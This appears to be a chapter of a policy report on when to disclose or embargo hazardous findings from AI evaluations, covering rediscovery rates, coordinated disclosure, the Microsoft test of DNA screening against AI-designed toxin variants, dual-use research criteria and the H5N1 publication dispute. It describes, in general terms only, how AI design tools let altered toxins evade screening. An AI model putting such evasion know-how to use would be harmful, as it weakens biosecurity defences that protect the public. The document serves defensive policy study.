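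The table below shows what share of the marginal hazard an embargo removes at different rates of rediscovery by attackers. It assumes that only rediscovery changes the hazard, so an embargo of E years removes a share of 1 − e^(−rE), where r is the yearly rate. The last two rates are invented.

| Yearly rate r | Half-life | Hazard removed by a 90-day embargo | Hazard removed by a 12-month embargo |
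|---|---|---|---|
| 0.057 (RAND) | 12 years | 1.4% | 5.5% |
| 0.127 (Herr and colleagues, read as a yearly rate) | 5.5 years | 3.1% | 12% |
| 1 | 8 months | 22% | 63% |
| 4 | 2 months | 63% | 98% |

At the measured rates, a short embargo by itself postpones the harm by a few months but prevents almost none of it. It is useful only if something else reduces the harm in the meantime, above all a fix. At the fastest rate, a year's embargo removes nearly all the marginal hazard, but only because attackers have found the information themselves by then, and defenders who relied on the report have gone without it for that year.

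Software flaws are also an imperfect guide. Most of the rediscoveries that Herr and colleagues could count came from people who reported flaws to the maker, but T depends on attackers, who seldom announce what they find. Nobody has measured a half-life for findings in an AI evaluation, such as an elicitation method.

### What AI has done to the rates

Both studies cover a period when people searched for flaws by hand or with much weaker automated tools. By 2026, AI models could search large amounts of code themselves. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. The fact that a flaw has survived years of human review is therefore poor evidence that it will stay hidden.

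Models also make it more likely that people will find the same flaws independently, because people who give the same model the same code will tend to get the same results, while people searching by hand follow different habits and hunches. The rate of rediscovery should jump when a capable model becomes widely available, then fall once the flaws it can find are gone. It is unclear how far the rate has risen, because there seems to be no comparable study since the two from 2017. For flaws that a current model can find, the half-lives in those studies are best read as upper limits, and the invented rates in the table may be closer to the truth.

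AI models can search for prompts and other elicitation methods, so they probably reduce how long these methods stay secret much more than they reduce how long laboratory results do.

### Coordinated disclosure

Security researchers have a standard procedure, called coordinated disclosure, for the period before a fix exists. Whoever finds a weakness tells the people who can repair it first and the public later, on an agreed schedule. The procedure usually has four steps.

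1. The finder sends the software's maker a private report, with enough detail to reproduce the flaw, and says when publication will follow.
2. The maker has until a deadline to produce a fix. The best-known norm is 90 days, which Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, did much to establish.
3. The finder may grant an extension. Project Zero allows up to 14 days if the maker expects to have a fix ready in that time.
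4. The finder publishes. If the maker fixes the flaw in time, Project Zero waits 30 days after the fix before giving technical details, so that users can install it. If the maker misses the deadline, Project Zero publishes anyway.

The deadline exists because a private report gives a slow maker little reason to hurry. The threat of publication gives it a reason, but only if the finder is prepared to publish, sometimes while the flaw can still be exploited. Finders accept the resulting harm in a few cases to get faster repairs in the rest.

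Embargo periods vary. The CERT Coordination Center, a clearing house for software flaws at Carnegie Mellon University, normally publishes after 45 days. Project Zero allows only seven days when attackers are already using a flaw, since secrecy then mainly keeps users from protecting themselves. In July 2025 it also began announcing, about a week after each report, which company and product the report concerned. These announcements don't describe the flaw, so attackers learn which product to examine but little about what to look for.

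Anthropic had to apply the procedure on a much larger scale with Claude Mythos Preview. It said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that more than 99% of them still had no fix. Anthropic in effect embargoed the tool as well as its findings. It kept the model from the general public and gave access to a group of large technology companies and maintainers of important software, so they could find and repair flaws in their own code before attackers had a tool as good.

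Anthropic had people check the model's reports before sending them to maintainers. It allowed up to 90 days for a fix and another 45 before publishing details. It described a few repaired flaws fully, and for others it published only a cryptographic hash of its write-up, a method Bricman proposed for answer keys. When Anthropic later releases the write-up, anyone can hash it and confirm that it has not changed since April. The hash does not show that the finding is correct, but an evaluator could use one to commit to a result when a model is released without revealing the result.

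Other developers use different timetables. Google applies its 90-day rule to flaws that its AI agent Big Sleep finds. OpenAI's 2025 policy on flaws in other organisations' software sets no deadline by default. Without a deadline, a software maker has time to complete a difficult repair, but one that is doing nothing is under less pressure to start.

The 90-day norm assumes that the maker can write a fix in 90 days. A volunteer who maintains a small program may manage this for one report a year but not for fifty in a month. If models find flaws faster than people can repair them, more unrepaired flaws will be published under a fixed deadline than before, while a longer deadline will give attackers with similar models more time to find those flaws. Models can also write fixes, which may ease the problem, but someone still has to test each fix and persuade users to install it.

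### Where there is nothing to patch

Coordinated disclosure carries over well to safeguard weaknesses in a model that its developer hosts, but badly to a dangerous ability in a downloadable model, because the developer cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded.

In biology there is often no fix. No company can send out an update that removes a dangerous property from a virus, so a disclosure deadline can't pressure anyone into releasing one. A vaccine or drug may take years, if it comes at all. If evaluators hold back a finding about such a property for 90 days, publishing it then is about as hazardous as publishing it immediately.

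James Diggans of Twist Bioscience told the National Academies workshop that his company had started from a standard cybersecurity framework for assessing vulnerabilities, which helped but did not fully capture the risks of computational biology tools. One difference from cybersecurity helps defenders. Tessa Alexanian of the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, explained on a Microsoft Research podcast that a biological design can do no harm until someone physically makes it. Companies that make DNA to order can check their customers' orders, and their screening software can be patched, unlike a virus.

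### The test of DNA screening

The fullest example of an embargo in biosecurity concerns that software. In late 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, wanted a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. He and his colleague Bruce Wittmann used freely available AI design tools to produce thousands of altered versions of a well-known toxin, entirely on computers. They asked DNA suppliers, including Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, whether their screening would catch orders for them. Almost all the altered versions passed the screening.

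The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, reports that a biosecurity official from the US National Security Council held up the paper at the workshop and advised the team that it probably should not distribute the paper. The team turned to Microsoft's security staff and modelled its response on a computer emergency response team, which contains a vulnerability while others repair it.

The team then had to decide whom to tell. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, it reasoned that anyone with the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours was already close enough to include. Jacob Beal of RTX BBN Technologies, which makes screening software, said there was "no point in trying to erect a door behind them". This applies the availability criterion to people, since telling someone who could find the weakness in a few hours adds almost no hazard and may recruit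 a defender.

The first repair took one or two weeks. To learn whether it would work beyond one toxin, Wittmann's group widened the test to 72 proteins: 62 toxins subject to export controls or similar concern, and 10 viral proteins. For each, the group generated a few hundred to a couple of thousand altered versions. It could not safely make these, so it predicted the structures of about 70,000 of them by computer and ranked them by how likely they were to behave like the original. A good screening tool should flag the highest-ranked ones.

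Before the repairs, the tools' performance varied widely, and in some cases they barely flagged any of the highest-ranked versions. The repaired tools flagged many more, but Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* reports that about 3% of the variants still got through. It adds that nobody made the proteins, so it is unclear whether the altered versions would have worked.

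The team kept its findings confidential while the repairs spread, then released them in stages.

| Date | Step | Time since discovery |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | The team shows the weakness to a small group at the workshop | None |
| Within two weeks | Software makers repair the weakness for the first toxin | Under a month |
| About July 2024 | The team briefs DNA companies worldwide, through their industry consortium, and points them to the updated software | 9 months |
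| December 2024 | The team posts a preprint with many details removed | 14 months |
| 2 October 2025 | *Science* publishes the paper with much of the detail restored | 24 months |

A strict 90-day deadline would have expired in about January 2024, after the narrow repair but about six months before most companies heard about the general one. The longer embargo was easy to justify until July 2024, because the team was testing repairs that companies would soon be able to install. The remaining fifteen months are harder to justify as protection. Wittmann said the team wrote and expanded the paper within months, then spent between a year and a half and nearly two years deciding what to include and how to release it. Government agencies and biosecurity organisations gave contradictory advice, and *Science*'s peer reviewers asked for sensitive details that the team had left out.

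The solution was to print most of the study and restrict access to the rest. The authors asked of each item what an attacker could do with it that they could not do by assembling the open-source tools themselves. Alexanian described three tiers of restricted material:

- The altered sequences might make an attacker's life a bit easier.
- The sequences together with a record of which ones the software had flagged might make it quite a bit easier.
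- The finished code might really help.

Researchers apply to IBBIS for these. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, applicants give their identity, affiliation and intended use, an expert committee reviews the request, and approved applicants sign an agreement with non-disclosure terms. IBBIS tells rejected applicants why, so they can respond. The arrangement has no expiry date, but IBBIS can declassify material when the risk subsides and hand custody to another organisation if it closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for the program. The company believes this was the first time a leading journal formally endorsed tiered access to manage an information hazard.

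Even with many details removed, the preprint showed the value of including data. Alexanian recalled that in January 2025 scientists who had signed a set of commitments on responsible protein design found its arguments much more convincing than earlier warnings about AI and biology. Those warnings often contained little data, which she attributed to fear of information hazards. Removing the evidence from a warning may make it safe to publish but leave it unable to persuade anyone who could act on it.

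The hazard may also have been smaller than the team feared in 2023. In a later laboratory test with harmless proteins, researchers found evidence that current design tools may not be able to produce proteins that both work and evade the repaired software. Diggans told reporters that "close to zero" people have tried to produce malicious proteins. These facts were little help at the outset, because the laboratory result came later and a low number of attempts is weak reassurance when one success could be very serious.

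Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) gave the repaired screening software a harder test in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*. Two of the four tools handled it without further changes, and upgraded versions of the other two did better than before. The researchers still expect this kind of screening to become less effective as design tools improve, and they report that no alternative is ready for use. They withheld this study's supplementary data too, with access through IBBIS. If screening does weaken, the restricted material from 2023 could become more hazardous again, which is a reason to review it when design tools improve rather than release it after a set number of years. Diggans would like the study repeated every six months, because the design tools it used were already two years old when the paper was published.

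### The 12-month option

The embargo in the Frontier Model Forum's reporting brief limits information about a particular model's specific weaknesses to the developer and a few others who need it. They may share it more widely once a patch has reduced the risk, or after a preset time, "e.g., 12 months". The Forum gives no reason for choosing that example.

The brief also does not specify who would learn of the weakness after 12 months. If "more widely" means the public, the passage conflicts with the brief's advice elsewhere to keep findings that point to an exploitable weakness out of public reports until the developer has fixed it, however long that takes. There is no conflict if it means the trusted networks of researchers, developers and agencies that the Forum describes.

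A developer that hosts its own model should normally patch a weakness long before the twelve-month embargo ends, so the time limit matters only if the developer is slow. Even then it puts little pressure on the developer, because it is four times as long as the software norm. If nobody can fix the weakness, as with a downloadable model, waiting a year reduces the hazard only slightly unless something else changes. At the rates measured for software, between 88% and 95% of the hazard would remain at the end of the year. Users may have moved to newer models by then, since OpenAI alone went from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2 Astra between July and November 2026. But attackers can keep using an old model as long as it is useful to them, and its successors may share the weakness.

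Twelve months fits the DNA screening case fairly well, since a general repair reached the industry after nine or ten months. That may be about right when several organisations have to cooperate on a defence, rather than one company changing its own servers.

The strongest argument for a time limit is that the Forum's members are the developers themselves. If a developer doesn't have to publish until it has fixed a weakness, it can keep an embarrassing one private indefinitely by not fixing it. The time limit is the only part of the rule that works against this, but making publication automatic when the limit expires would sometimes release a dangerous method with no defence in place.

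Evaluators could avoid both by disclosing early that a weakness of a certain seriousness exists, perhaps with a hash of the full report, and holding back the method. At 12 months they would publish the method unless whoever wanted to keep it private could name the event they were waiting for, such as the end of tests on a repair or the withdrawal of a model, and give a new date for it. Someone other than the developer would have to judge whether that answer was good enough. There may be no such event for a biological finding with no prospect of a defence, and it would then be honest to call the restriction indefinite and set a date to review it.

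## Dual-use research criteria applied to AI capability evaluations

Since 2007, biosecurity reviewers in the United States have had written criteria for identifying findings that others might misuse. AI evaluators could borrow these criteria instead of inventing their own. But the criteria were written for experiments on living organisms, while most AI evaluation reports describe questions, scores and software.

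### "Directly misapplied"

These tests center on dual-use research of concern (DURC). *Responsible Communication of Life Sciences Research with Dual Use Potential* gives the definition that the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the US government, proposed in June 2007. Research qualifies if one can reasonably expect it to provide knowledge, products or technologies that others could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture, plants, animals, the environment or materiel (equipment and supplies).

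The definition covers research that could be "directly misapplied". The board thought that most life-science research arguably has some potential for misuse, so without "directly" the definition would have covered nearly all of it. The board thought that information on making a seasonal flu strain as deadly as the 1918 pandemic strain would probably qualify, but that standard genetic studies of what makes an organism harmful probably would not, even though an attacker might learn something from them.

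A finding can be hazardous even if an attacker could not use it alone. The board also asked reviewers whether an attacker would have to combine a finding with other information, and whether that other information was already available. Disclosing a finding that is already public adds little hazard, but if everything except the finding is public, disclosing it may give an attacker the only information they lacked.

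The definition covers two terms in the formula for marginal hazard, p (the chance of success with the disclosure) and L (the loss), but omits q (the chance of success without the disclosure). A reviewer who uses only the definition would therefore flag a manual that anyone can already download and pass an elicitation method developed on harmless tasks, although the method could add far more hazard than the manual.

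### The experiments of concern

The board also named seven kinds of result that deserve particular care, adapting a list of "experiments of concern" from a 2004 National Research Council report. They cover research that could help someone to:

- make a biological agent or toxin more harmful
- disrupt immunity or the effectiveness of a vaccine
- make an agent resistant to treatment or harder to detect
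- make it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
- change which hosts or tissues it infects
- make a host population more susceptible
- create a new agent, or bring back an eradicated or extinct one.

Reviewers can use the list to decide which results to examine most closely, but being on it does not automatically make a result DURC, and results outside it can still meet the definition.

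The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012) used the board's list of seven effects to limit which research was reviewed. Review focused on research that involved at least one of 15 named agents and toxins and that produced, or could reasonably be expected to produce, one of the seven effects. Officials asked whether research met the definition only if it satisfied both conditions, which spared most laboratory researchers any paperwork. The board's categories describe knowledge that could enable a dangerous result, whereas the policy describes experiments on particular organisms. An answer key that explained how to obtain one of the seven effects would fit the board's categories, but it involves no organism, so it would probably never reach a reviewer under the policy.

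### The 2007 questions about communication

The board's list of questions for deciding whether and how to communicate a finding is the part of its work closest to an evaluator's problem. Reviewers ask what information the finding provides, how novel it is, whether someone could directly misuse it, whether it points out a weakness in public health preparedness, and how soon someone could exploit it. A companion list for assessing the research itself adds questions about the skill and equipment an attacker would need and about existing countermeasures. Neither list specifies how much weight each answer should have, so two reviewers could agree on every answer and still disagree about publication.

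The board also asked reviewers to consider whether the public might misunderstand a finding or the press might sensationalise it. Its main concern was public trust, but the question also helps judge an attention hazard, since a sensational headline reaches people who would never read the paper.

If the risk seems real, the board's tool offers choices about content, timing and distribution:

- **Content:** publish the finding as it is, add context, or "decouple" the worrying details from the useful science and leave them out.
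- **Timing:** publish now, or wait for a clearly defined endpoint that everyone involved has agreed on.
- **Distribution:** give it to everyone, to selected people who need to know, or to nobody outside.

The board thought restriction should be a rare exception. It also noted that most journals cannot limit who reads an article, so restricted distribution makes more sense earlier, for example when health officials need time to prepare a countermeasure. AI evaluators can restrict distribution more easily because they often write one report for a developer or government and another for the public.

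The board intended these questions for more than finished manuscripts, pointing out that researchers also reveal their work in funding applications, seminars, posters and project web pages. The milk-supply paper illustrates the problem, since journalists had copies before the government objected to its publication. For an AI evaluation, the questions would also apply to the first draft of the tasks, the contract with outside testers and the briefing for the developer.

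### From the 2012 policy to the 2026 policy

The 2012 policy followed a dispute over two papers on the H5N1 bird flu virus. It told federal agencies to review the research they funded or conducted and to draw up a plan for reducing the risks of any project that met the definition of dual-use research of concern. The plan could change the experiment or specify when, where and in what detail the researchers would communicate their results. If that was not enough, the agency could request voluntary redaction of the publication, classify the work, or end its funding. A companion policy, announced in September 2014 (Federal Register, 2014), set out the responsibilities of research institutions.

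In May 2024 the government merged these policies with a 2017 framework for the most dangerous pathogens. The resulting *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) covered many more agents and listed nine outcomes instead of seven. The consequences of misuse no longer had to be broad, and research now counted if someone could misapply its results "with no, or only minor, modification". This wording is easier to apply than the earlier "directly", because a reviewer can ask what a reader would have to change.

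The 2024 policy also encouraged institutions, without requiring them, to oversee computational research that could produce models directly enabling someone to design a new agent or toxin, or a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential. It encouraged them to plan how to share the results responsibly.

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the day before, President Trump issued an executive order on the safety and security of biological research. According to *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*, a web page of the US health department's preparedness office (ASPR), the order required agencies to "revise or replace" the policy. The order withdrew support for the policy, but the formal replacement came more than fourteen months later.

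That replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July 2026. It prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research and does not define DURC. It defines the prohibited research as work with a biological agent that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes and could have significant negative consequences for society. The outcomes are nearly the same as those on the 2012 list, but the policy no longer lists named pathogens. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes this as a change to a risk-based approach centred on the potential consequences of research.

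Officials applying the 2026 policy mainly decide whether the government may fund the research, rather than looking for less risky ways to do and communicate it, as they did under the 2012 policy.

### Publication and computation under the 2026 policy

The policy's one short paragraph on publication is mostly optional. Authors must describe the precautions they took, any steps the funder required to reduce information risks, and the status of their institution's review, but only if the journal advises authors to identify research that the policy covers. Journals "should consider" setting up review procedures for potential gain-of-function research, and editors "could consider" reviewing such manuscripts more strictly than usual.

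Other parts of the policy concern disclosure indirectly. Researchers have to consider "informational" and "epistemic" risks when they classify their own work. A project's risk plan can include warning a journal before submission. The policy's definition of a harmful consequence "could include an information hazard". But these provisions apply only to research with a biological agent, so an information hazard from a document that involves no agent does not trigger the review. Research institutions are also to avoid publicly releasing information that compromises national security. Read literally, this could cover an evaluation report, but the policy provides no test for deciding when it does. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary that shares the policy's title, states that the government does not intend the policy to impede researchers'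 ability to publish.

The policy prohibits purely computational research, including the use of software to design new biological agents, only if it involves an "entity of concern", such as an institution in a country on a government list. Other computational work comes under the policy once someone proposes to make or modify a resulting agent that would meet the definition. Leaders of AI companies have also asked for controls on the step from design to organism. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed an open letter in June 2026 calling for mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders.

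The White House science office will convene a group of agencies to monitor advances where biology and AI meet. The policy gives the group no power to approve, delay or restrict anything, although Nextgov calls it an oversight body that will review how people use the technology.

Most AI evaluations would fall outside the policy because they are privately funded. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, federal policy generally does not cover privately funded research, apart from rules on possessing, using and transferring certain dangerous agents. A university that receives federal money for life sciences must check all its life-science research against the policy's definitions, whoever funds it. An AI company that receives no such money is only strongly encouraged to set up equivalent procedures,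 so the same evaluation could need a check at the university but not at the company.

### Three evaluation reports

The Virology Capabilities Test, Active Site's trial with novices, and the study in which Lee and colleagues had AI models operate biological design programs are examples of three common kinds of evaluation. The table applies the tests in order to a report on each kind.

| Test | Troubleshooting benchmark | Novice laboratory trial | Agent using design tools |
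|---|---|---|---|
| Does the work involve one of the 15 agents on the 2012 list? | No, only questions about laboratory work | No, only harmless materials | No, only computation |
| Does it produce one of the seven effects? | No | No | No, unless the task is to design one |
| Could someone directly misapply the report? | The scores, no; an answer key, possibly | The success rates, no; a full protocol, possibly | The scores, no; working code, possibly |
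| Does the 2024 advice on computation cover it? | No | No | Only if the work could produce a model that directly enables dangerous designs |
| Does the 2026 ban on gain-of-function funding cover it? | No | No | No, until someone plans to make a dangerous design |

None of the three reports would be subject to compulsory review, mostly for reasons that have little to do with what a reader could learn from them. The 2007 questions distinguish between them better.

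The question about novelty gives a reason to withhold the benchmark's answer key, because the experts' low scores suggest that some of the answers are not common knowledge, even allowing for the strict marking. The question about direct misuse gives a reason to disclose it, because the test excludes explicitly hazardous material and an answer mostly helps someone who is already attempting the work. The board's option of decoupling suits this case, since evaluators can publish the scores, the number of questions and the marking method, and keep the key private. The scores still need context, because a headline about a chatbot beating virologists is the kind of sensational finding the board had in mind.

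The board's tool fits the trial less well. One of its questions is how much technical skill an attacker would need, which the trial tried to measure. A reviewer of another paper could use the trial's result instead of guessing. The tool covers this benefit only under the general heading of usefulness to science.

The trial also shows a weakness in judging risk by the materials used. The materials were harmless, but a detailed protocol for the tasks could teach some of the skills needed to produce a dangerous virus. Criteria based on the agent handled will clear every well-designed proxy task, so a reviewer judging what readers could learn has to consider the dangerous work that the task stands in for.

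The timing of review also matters, because a committee approves a trial's design before anyone knows the result. A finding that AI made no clear difference is fairly safe to report in detail. If novices had succeeded five times as often with AI, publishing the prompts that helped them would need more care. For the equivalent problem in the laboratory, the 2026 policy requires researchers to assess their work continuously and stop if it comes to meet the definition of potential gain-of-function research. Evaluators would not need to stop a trial for this reason, but they could schedule a second review for when the results arrive.

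The test of AI agents passes most easily on paper, but it may deserve the most attention. The 2024 advice concerned research that develops dangerous models, so a team that connects existing models to existing programs would probably fall outside it. Yet the connecting code may work as well for a harmful request as for a harmless one. The phrase "no, or only minor, modification" covers this case better than "directly" does. The change that Urbina and his colleagues made to their drug-design software was minor in this sense. A reviewer could ask whether changing only the request would make the published set-up harmful. If so, the evaluators could publish the results and describe the set-up only in general terms. The questions about skill and equipment may still favour release, since a reader would have to make whatever the software designed.

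### Adapting the categories to AI

*Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2024) lists the AI abilities that correspond to each of the seven categories in the 2012 policy. For example, it pairs the category for changing which hosts an agent infects with the ability to design genes or proteins with that effect, and the category for bringing back an extinct agent with AI help on detailed laboratory protocols. The journal version is *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025).

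Some researchers argue that evaluations should test for capabilities instead of particular pathogens or attack scenarios. Lists of pathogens give clear rules, but modern biotechnology increasingly moves traits between organisms, and a list can make people less watchful for anything not on it. The researchers also think that testing whether a model helps with "bioweapons planning" is too vague and too narrow. They want evaluators to ask whether the model would substantially simplify, accelerate or enable work that could cause a pandemic in people, animals or plants, whether or not anyone intends harm. They would ignore smaller dangers, because testing for every possible misuse would be unworkable and would hold back too much science.

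The proposal is designed for deciding what to test, so it does not directly address what to publish. A reviewer can still apply it to publication by asking which of the seven abilities a report would help a reader gain. The troubleshooting benchmark, which the 2012 gate would have ignored, comes closest to the category on re-creating agents because both concern help with laboratory protocols. The agent test may fall under several categories that involve design. The novice trial is harder to place because it measures people as well as models.

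Pannu and colleagues stress that how dangerous one capability is depends on which others it could be combined with. They note that nobody had published a study of how language models, biological models and automated laboratories together change the risk. A report on an agent that operates design software adds evidence on that question, so the report is more valuable to defenders and possibly more useful to attackers.

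They also describe how weak a precaution can be when only one group takes it. The developers of a model trained on genomes excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from its training data. Within a few weeks, other scientists had retrained the open model on data from such viruses. Evaluators who remove the hazardous questions from a public test could face the same problem if other teams publish similar questions.

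Pannu and colleagues reviewed what twelve leading developers had published by March 2024 and found that six had published nothing about biological evaluations. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had described their methods in detail, and even they kept their test questions private. To address the hazard of disclosure, Pannu and colleagues recommend that policymakers consider secure infrastructure through which developers could share evaluations with one another and with governments. This would let specialists compare methods without publishing them, but it would not help independent researchers or the public check a company's claims. The proposal also sets no threshold for how much acceleration is too much, which Pannu and colleagues admit is difficult to quantify.

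*Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, a later paper, moves risk-benefit review even earlier, partly because the same model can design antibodies against a flu protein or improve how a virus binds to human cells. If the beneficial and harmful uses are that close, they may be hard to separate at publication, and the decisions developers make when choosing training data may matter more.

### Whether to extend the criteria

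Advocates of extending the dual-use criteria to AI evaluations can point to nearly two decades of experience with them. Pannu and colleagues want AI evaluators to draw on that experience, and note that reviewers have already used the dual-use categories to decide what information to share. The policies also call for review by people who did not do the work. The 2026 policy requires committees of at least five qualified members with no conflict of interest in the research they review. An AI company that judges its own evaluation report has no such obligation. The board's graded options would also help, since evaluators who consider only publishing or withholding may withhold a whole report to keep one page from being published.

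Critics can cite a 1985 presidential directive, which, as the National Academies recount, declared that "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted". Under that approach, the government should classify what it needs to control and leave the rest open, because researchers cannot plan around a vague middle category. The argument is strongest for academic evaluators and weaker for a company testing its own product, which isn't doing fundamental research in the usual sense and already keeps much of its work private.

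The criteria also fit badly with the purpose of a safety evaluation. One of the board's questions is whether a finding reveals a weakness in public health preparedness. That would be unusual in most biology papers, but dangerous-capability evaluations are meant to find such weaknesses. An evaluator who treated a "yes" as a reason to withhold would publish only reassuring results. The question is useful for evaluations only if the reviewer also asks whether defenders can act on the weakness before attackers can.

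A broader definition would also flag many harmless reports. Suppose that 2 of 200 evaluation reports are seriously hazardous, and that the extended criteria catch both but also flag a tenth of the others. Reviewers would then flag about 22 reports, 20 of them unnecessarily. These false alarms are tolerable if a flag means a second reader and a week's delay, but they do much more harm if companies treat a flag as a reason to publish nothing. The board insisted that calling research DURC should lead people to think carefully about it, not to stop it or keep it secret, but an evaluator with an embarrassing result might use the label as an excuse to withhold it.

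The criteria would leave gaps even if everyone used them in good faith. They cover only biology, so they do not help a team decide whether to publish a cyber evaluation. They do not address how much a description of elicitation would help with tasks other than the one tested. The board also acknowledged that any evaluation of dual-use potential is subjective and depends on the reviewer's knowledge, experience and judgement.

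The case for borrowing the 2007 questions is therefore much stronger than the case for borrowing the DURC category or the lists of agents. The questions need two changes for this use. Reviewers should ask how well a given attacker would do without the report, which the definition omits, and they should judge a harmless task by the dangerous task it stands in for. Evaluators could adopt both now, because neither requires new federal policy. Finding independent reviewers for private companies is harder, since the 2026 policy doesn't require those companies to use them.

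## How journals have decided

Reviewers can use the dual-use criteria to decide what to ask about a paper. Journal editors have had to decide on individual manuscripts, and some of their decisions are on record.

### The editors' statement of 2003

On 9 January 2003 the National Academy of Sciences held a workshop on whether research papers might help terrorists, a question that had become urgent after the attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters. The next day a group of journal editors held their own meeting with scientists and government officials to look for a common approach. The 32 people who signed the resulting statement included the editors of *Nature*, *Science* and PNAS, and Eckard Wimmer, whose laboratory had synthesised poliovirus the year before.

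The Journal Editors and Authors Group agreed in its *Preamble Statement on Scientific Publication and Security* (2003) that some information is too dangerous to publish, although its members could not "capture it with lists or definitions". The group committed to publishing papers in enough detail for others to reproduce the work, and asked journals to consider how to review papers that raise security issues. It also held that if an editor concludes that the potential harm of publication outweighs the potential benefit to society, "the paper should be modified, or not be published".

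These commitments conflict in the hard cases, because other scientists cannot reproduce a paper's results without its methods. The editors gave no rule for settling the conflict. They also left out the baseline, so an editor who follows their wording exactly weighs a paper's possible harm against its benefits without asking how much of that harm would happen anyway.

### What happens to a flagged paper

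An author, referee or editor can be the first to raise a concern about a paper. At the journals of the American Society for Microbiology (ASM), a Responsible Publications Committee gives flagged papers an extra review by a varied group of experts. Other journals handle these papers case by case. Valda Vinson of *Science* told the National Academies workshop that editors typically consult several experts about a borderline paper, and that journals have no good general solution. Editors can also ask the government for advice, but they don't have to follow it.

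An editor can then publish the paper, ask for changes, withhold part of it or refuse it. Withholding part means making an exception to the journal's rules, since most journals expect authors to share their data and code. According to Vinson, authors ask for exceptions on three grounds. Editors often reject claims of commercial secrecy, they accept privacy claims if the authors anonymise what they can, and they handle biosecurity claims case by case.

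Editors have almost always published in full. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*, a paper on dual-use research, adds that they usually ask the authors for more detail about safety and security measures, and often print an editorial on the work's scientific value. These additions may reassure the public, but they don't change the marginal hazard, because an attacker can still read the methods.

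The paper attributes the pattern to the 1985 presidential directive on fundamental research, which, according to the paper, rules out redaction unless export controls apply. This is true of redactions the government imposes, but authors and editors can agree to leave something out, and the 2012 dual-use policy allowed agencies to ask them to.

### The H5N1 papers

The H5N1 bird flu virus rarely infects people, but by 2011 about 60% of those known to have caught it had died. Until that year nobody knew whether it could become able to spread through the air between mammals. Then two teams funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) reported modified viruses that spread this way between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands sent his paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison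 sent his to *Nature*.

Referees and editors at both journals noticed the potential for misuse, and the US government asked the NSABB, its biosecurity advisory board, to review the manuscripts. In its one earlier case, in 2005, the board had quickly supported publishing the reconstruction of the 1918 flu virus, according to *Restricted Science* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye, 2014). This time it unanimously recommended that the journals print the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. It also wanted the authors to explain the purpose of the work and their safety measures. The health department passed this advice to the authors and journals in December 2011, and the government began work on a secure way to give the details to people with a legitimate need.

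The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints the article in which board members gave their reasons. They judged the possible harm to be "of unusually high magnitude", partly because one of the modified viruses seemed to have remained highly lethal. They feared the details would help "some person, organization, or government" to make something similar. They thought publishing only the basic result would secure most of the benefit, since governments could start to prepare once they knew the danger was real. They did not discuss which kinds of attacker could have used the details or how far such an attacker would have got without them.

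Meanwhile, 39 flu researchers, including the lead authors, had announced a 60-day pause in this kind of experiment. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, the pause lasted about a year.

In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva, some of them from countries where the virus was circulating. They read both the full and the redacted versions under tight security and favoured full publication. They said the teams had used familiar methods, so a knowledgeable scientist could work out what the journals had removed. Health agencies could also use the list of mutations to look for dangerous strains in the wild. Nobody had a confidential way to send the details to laboratories in many countries, or could set one up in time. The participants still wanted the journals to wait for a review of laboratory safety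 and a plan for explaining the work to the public. Some of them had been directly involved in the research, so their consensus carries less weight than a consensus among outsiders would.

The board met again on 29 and 30 March. It considered revised manuscripts and unpublished data on the spread of the virus, received a classified security briefing, and questioned the authors. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after further corrections.

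The majority concluded that the mutations described in the papers did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. They added that any information enabling such a virus should be left out of the papers. They also feared that other countries would see the United States as hiding useful health information and would cooperate less on flu. The six dissenters thought that Fouchier's modified viruses appeared to be as dangerous as the original strain, so his paper would enable misuse in the near term. They also doubted the benefits, because wild viruses might evolve by other routes and health agencies could not detect a new strain fast enough to stop it spreading.

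The NIH director and the health secretary accepted the majority's view in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper online on 2 May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's later that year.

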